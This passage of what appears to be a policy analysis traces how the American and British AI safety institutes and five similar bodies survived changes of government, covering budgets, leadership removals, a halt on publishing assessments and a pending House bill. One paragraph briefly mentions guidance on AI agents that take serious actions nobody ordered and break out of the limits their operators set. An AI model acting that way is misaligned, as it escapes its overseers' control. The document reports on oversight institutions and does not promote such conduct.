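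The centre's leadership was much less stable than its budget. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

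The administration also reduced what outsiders could learn about the centre's work. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

A likely reason for the halt is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order calls for a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and gives the work to the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security bodies. NIST has no part in that process, though it helps with a related framework under which companies would disclose their models. When test results are secret, it is awkward for a civilian agency to publish its own. Nobody in the administration has confirmed this explanation.

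The halt was narrower than some reports suggest. The Associated Press wrote that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", but three publications from the autumn show that other kinds of work continued:

- In October the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take.
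- Later that month the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partnership dates from February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute.
- In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a person to do something, as described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

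NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. Either the halt began after that assessment or it allowed exceptions for Chinese models.

The October guidance also shows that much of the original mission survived the change of vocabulary. It covers agents that break out of the limits their operators set, a form of the loss of human control that the British taskforce demonstrated to ministers at Bletchley. The centre calls this incident response and draws on existing cybersecurity rules.

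In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics feared political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. An informal arrangement leaves few records, so outsiders will find it hard to tell which view is right.

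The centre has also had little influence on the largest decisions. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the centre's role in both cases as peripheral. The centre's staff seem to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

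Whether this counts as survival depends on which part of the definition one stresses. The centre had kept its budget ceiling and continued to test models, and as of July Paul Christiano was still its head of AI safety. It had lost several other staff, its public assessments and most of its influence on policy. The American institute therefore outlasted the government that founded it, but in a weaker form.

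### The bill to put the centre into law

Because no statute protects the centre, a commerce secretary could close it by an administrative decision. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that would change this by adding the centre to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records a vote of 29 to 0 in favour on 25 June.

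As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The centre would have no power to regulate, but its director could make voluntary agreements with companies, run classified and unclassified tests, and hire up to 15 specialists outside the usual pay rules.

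Obernolte himself thought the sum "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove the cap on specialists, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Transformer reports that a House rule also kept the committee from going above $20 million.

The bill would have prevented only some of the problems of 2026. It would require that the director be included in any White House process on AI policy, which might have stopped the centre from being bypassed over the Anthropic models. But the director would have no fixed term, so an administration could still dismiss one after four days. Publishing assessments would be optional, and the centre could not release a company's information without that company's consent. The centre's legal basis would expire five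 years after the bill became law.

The House had not voted on the bill by mid-November. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation, lists no action after the committee vote. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals from lawmakers that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the centre require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. That would make the centre far more powerful than the institute of 2023. However, the draft has only one Republican supporter so far, and most of its provisions would not apply for 18 months.

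### Britain's institute under Labour

The British institute fared much better under its new government. Labour won the July 2024 election and had little reason to protect Sunak's projects. It kept the institute, although a month after the election it shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that the Conservatives had announced, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the supercomputers to which the institute had priority access.

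In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This mostly changed the name, since testing for dangerous misuse had been central from the start. But the taskforce that preceded the institute had also shown ministers work on societal harms in 2023, and the new remit left less room for that.

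In November 2023 the British government promised to keep the institute's funding at its 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the institute still needed the money. The promise is hard to check because the government did not publish the 2024–25 figure with it. Two comparisons give an estimate of the present budget. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget, and Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American total of about $15 million. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year, or very roughly £60 million to £70 million.

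At that rate, the £100 million that Sunak gave the taskforce in 2023 would have run out in less than two years, so Labour must have found new money. To that extent it has kept the promise of a long-term institution, though it had no legal duty to do so and could easily have used the condition to abandon the promise.

The British institute's staff has grown to more than three times the size of the American centre's. Jade Leung is still chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ became interim director, continuing a link to the agency that began with the taskforce's advisory board.

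Companies' own reports suggest that the British testers are also more useful to them than the American ones. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The comparison may be unfair, since the American centre might have reported its findings privately or under classification. But public findings make an institute easier to defend when ministers look for savings.

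### The five other bodies

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him, and the opposition won the presidency in June 2025. The institute remained in the international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act, a general law on AI, in December 2024 after years of debate over various versions. The act allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not require the minister to do so.

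Japan's institute has worked under three prime ministers from the same party. One of them, Sanae Takaichi, asked other ministries to lend it staff in 2024, when she was a minister. The institute has no founding statute of its own and depends on the public agency that houses it.

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Justin Trudeau left office in March 2025, and the institute later published its advice on openness in testing under his successor, Mark Carney. Five-year funding helps a new institute through a change of leader because the institute continues unless someone decides to close it early. Keeping it open will be harder when the money ends in 2029.

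Singapore's Digital Trust Centre still lists its 2022 grant as its funding. Singapore has not had a change of government, so there is no evidence of whether the centre would survive one.

The EU's AI Office has the firmest legal position. The AI Act gives it the task of enforcing rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission could not close it without giving those duties to someone else. But the Commission could reduce the office's work as a safety institute, including its share of the network's joint tests, without amending the Act.

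### What kept the institutes alive

| Body | Change of government since founding | Legal basis | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Rival party, July 2024 | Ministerial decision | About £60–70 million a year (estimate) |
| United States | Rival party, January 2025 | Administrative decision; bill pending | Up to $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| South Korea | Rival party, June 2025 | AI Basic Act permits it | No figure published with its launch |
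| Japan | New prime ministers, same party | Unit of a public agency | Unclear at launch |
| Canada | New prime minister, same party | Budget decision | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | None | Designation by a government agency | S$50 million from 2022 |
| European Union | None | AI Act and Commission decision | €46.5 million at the start |

Neither the British nor the American institute had a statute, yet both outlasted the governments that founded them, so a statute was evidently not necessary for survival. It might matter more for independence. In 2026 the White House could remove a director, stop publications and draw the staff closer to itself partly because no law prevented it. The British institute had no stronger legal protection than the American centre, but British ministers wanted to use it.

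Funding does not explain why institutes survived either, because the American centre stayed open on a very small budget. Its low cost may even have helped, since closing it would have saved almost nothing relative to the federal budget while annoying companies and members of Congress from both parties.

The companies matter more, because in both countries they share models voluntarily and the institutes could not do their main work without them. By August 2026, OpenAI had asked American policymakers for more money and support for the centre. In 2025, Lutnick had argued for keeping it on the grounds that it offered industry a service. Companies gain from having one office to deal with and from being able to tell customers that the government has tested their models. But companies that want voluntary testing may well oppose the same body if it acquires binding powers.

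Staff expertise supports the other reasons. Transformer calls the American centre's staff some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, which gives other agencies a reason to consult it. But this advantage depends on keeping those staff, and several have left.

British and American politicians have most readily justified the institutes by their security uses. These uses explain the British institute's new name and its partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre, and they also come up often in the American debate. In his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, supported the centre as a way to strengthen cybersecurity while keeping the United States ahead of China.

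Justifying a civilian institute on security grounds is risky, however, because other agencies can make the same case. Trump gave the classified tests to the NSA and its partners for security reasons, and some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department. The British institute has so far avoided this by working with the security agencies while staying in the technology department.

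### Whether anyone cited a declaration

If the declarations helped the institutes survive, we would expect someone to have cited them when arguing to keep one. The best place to look is the United States, where the centre's future was most in doubt and politicians gave their reasons publicly.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 30 June 2026 to ask that the centre be allowed to publish again. In the letter, released by his office as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he praised its work on weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, its trusted position with American companies and the value of open findings for researchers. He did not mention Bletchley, Seoul or any undertaking to other governments. His silence is only modest evidence, because a senator trying to persuade a nationalist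 administration would probably have avoided an argument based on international commitments even if he believed it.

Obernolte's bill does not mention either declaration. Its one international provision would allow, but not require, the director to share information and exchange staff with "a center or institute similar to the Center" in another country, unless that country is a foreign adversary. The drafters assumed that such institutes exist, which is an indirect result of the summits and of other countries copying Britain.

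No government or legislature is known to have cited either declaration as a reason for keeping its institute. South Korea's institute and the international network have both cited the Seoul texts, but only to describe their own work. Campaigners in Germany and Australia cited international commitments to argue for new institutes.

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. Both still kept their institutes, the two best known of those that survived, and renamed them within four months. This suggests that the institutes' survival did not depend on their governments signing declarations.

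### How the summits may have helped

The summits may still have helped the institutes survive, even if nobody quoted the summit declarations. The best argument is that the Bletchley summit is the most likely reason the tasks in Biden's order went to a separate institute. If NIST had instead spread the work over its existing laboratories, Trump's revocation of the order might have quietly ended much of it. By January 2025 the institute had a name, a technical team and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies could defend it and Lutnick could rename it.

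This is a plausible account of how a summit can have lasting effects, but it depends on two uncertain assumptions: that the summit produced the separate institute, and that scattered work would have been easier to drop. NIST had begun its risk framework under a 2020 statute and would probably have continued it anyway. The testing of unreleased models would have been at greater risk, because it needed a team and the trust of companies.

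The existence of other institutes may also have protected each one. An administration that wants to influence how other countries test American models needs a representative at the network's meetings. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization, so his administration had no general attachment to international bodies. Yet it kept the centre in the network and told it to represent American interests abroad. NIST's recent news includes joint work between the centre and the British institute.

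The international side is probably worth more to Britain. Its institute coordinates the network and houses most of the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so closing it would have meant giving up a leading position that cost little to keep. Labour ministers had an obvious interest in keeping that position, even though Sunak had created it. No published document shows that they weighed it against the cost, and the institute's value to the security services may have been reason enough to keep it open.

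Both arguments credit the meetings, and the institutes that governments set up around them, with something the signed texts did not do. The Seoul annex deserves a little credit for its role in the network, but the Trump administration's reasons for staying in the network did not depend on the annex.
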